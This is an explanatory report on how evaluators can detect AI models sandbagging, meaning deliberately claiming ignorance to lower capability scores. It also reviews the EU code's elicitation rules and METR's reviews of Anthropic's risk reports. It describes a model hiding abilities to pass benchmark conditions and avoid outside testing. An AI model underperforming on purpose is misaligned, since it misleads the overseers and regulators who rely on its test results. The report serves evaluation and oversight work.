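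When the verdict is "undecided", the developer should compare its threshold with the highest possible score. The model in the earlier example got 88 of 200 questions right, or 44%, and left 90 without a usable answer: 70 claims of ignorance, 12 refusals and eight unreadable replies. Its highest possible score was therefore 178, or 89%, far above the threshold of 60%. The developer could then introduce the stronger safeguards, or run further tests that might show they are unnecessary. It shouldn't report the 44% as a measurement of what the model can do.

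A report should include the counts behind its verdict so that readers can check the reasoning. For the same model, it might read: "The model got 88 of 200 questions right and claimed ignorance on 70. When it had to answer those 70, it got 45 right, compared with 17 or 18 expected from guessing. At least some of the claims were therefore false, and the total of 133 correct answers is above our threshold of 120. We haven't established why the model made the false claims."

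### What the EU's code asks for

The elicitation rule in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explicitly mentions sandbagging. According to the Future of Life Institute's edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the rule requires developers that sign the code to at least match the methods available to people trying to misuse the model. The listed methods include fine-tuning, so the code supports a test that goes beyond asking questions.

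Several of the code's requirements are relevant to the methods in the table. Evaluation teams should have suitable access to the model, which may include its activations, its chain of thought and a helpful-only version if one exists. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. By comparison, the blue team had 240 person-hours to judge five models, or about two working weeks for three people.

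Teams must also have the engineering support to find software faults and refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". The rules on evaluation don't mention claims of ignorance, so a developer could follow them, remove every refusal and still count 70 "I don't know" answers as mistakes.

Signatories must bring in qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions. One covers models that are similarly safe to an existing model or safer, which partly means scoring no higher than that model on relevant benchmarks. A model that hid its abilities could meet the benchmark condition and might then escape the outside testing that could expose it. The exception also requires that the benchmarks follow the code's procedure for evaluations and that the developer has no other reason to think the risk has increased.

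Signing the code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may comply with the underlying law in other ways. That law has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models or recall them. Before releasing a model, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on how they identified, analysed and reduced its risks, according to the law firm BCLP.

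In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' published practices with the elicitation rule. The methods it found included flexible limits on how much a model could write and credit for one success in five attempts. Both can raise the score of a model that is trying, but they don't address a model that says "I don't know" all five times.

### What outside reviewers could check

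Anthropic publishes regular risk reports under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The August *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case on misalignment by claiming that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". The first limitation it lists is that those capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

METR, which evaluates AI models and developers' claims about risk, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that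 Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

That review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it, but did neither.

Reassurance based on limited capabilities is only as good as the evidence that the limits are real, because a model that deliberately underperformed in every relevant test would look as harmless as a weak one. Besides tests, reviewers can draw on how a model performs in real work. In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found the company's evidence on automated research inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. It relied partly on its own tests and partly on the lack of public reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Ordinary work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested, so consistently hiding an ability there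 would be harder. There is less evidence from real work for dangerous pathogens, because few people work on them.

The same review found that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing response as a negative one when summarising a staff survey about what the model could do.

Capability limits are also becoming harder to demonstrate. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR concluded that the tasks couldn't provide a bound. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report (2026)* notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have become too easy to measure further progress.

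METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had much greater access to private data for this work. Readers can't check most of it, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers advance faster.

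Crossing a threshold may also have less definite consequences than it once did. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a dispute over the third version of Anthropic's policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says it abandoned commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the changes as necessary for flexibility.

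Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can't properly audit developers until developers make standardised claims that someone could prove wrong. A developer could make a modest claim of this kind by publishing how many questions its model answered, refused and claimed not to know, on dangerous subjects and on matched harmless ones, along with the model's score when it had to answer. These figures wouldn't reveal any hazardous questions, and an outside evaluator with access to the same model could repeat the test.
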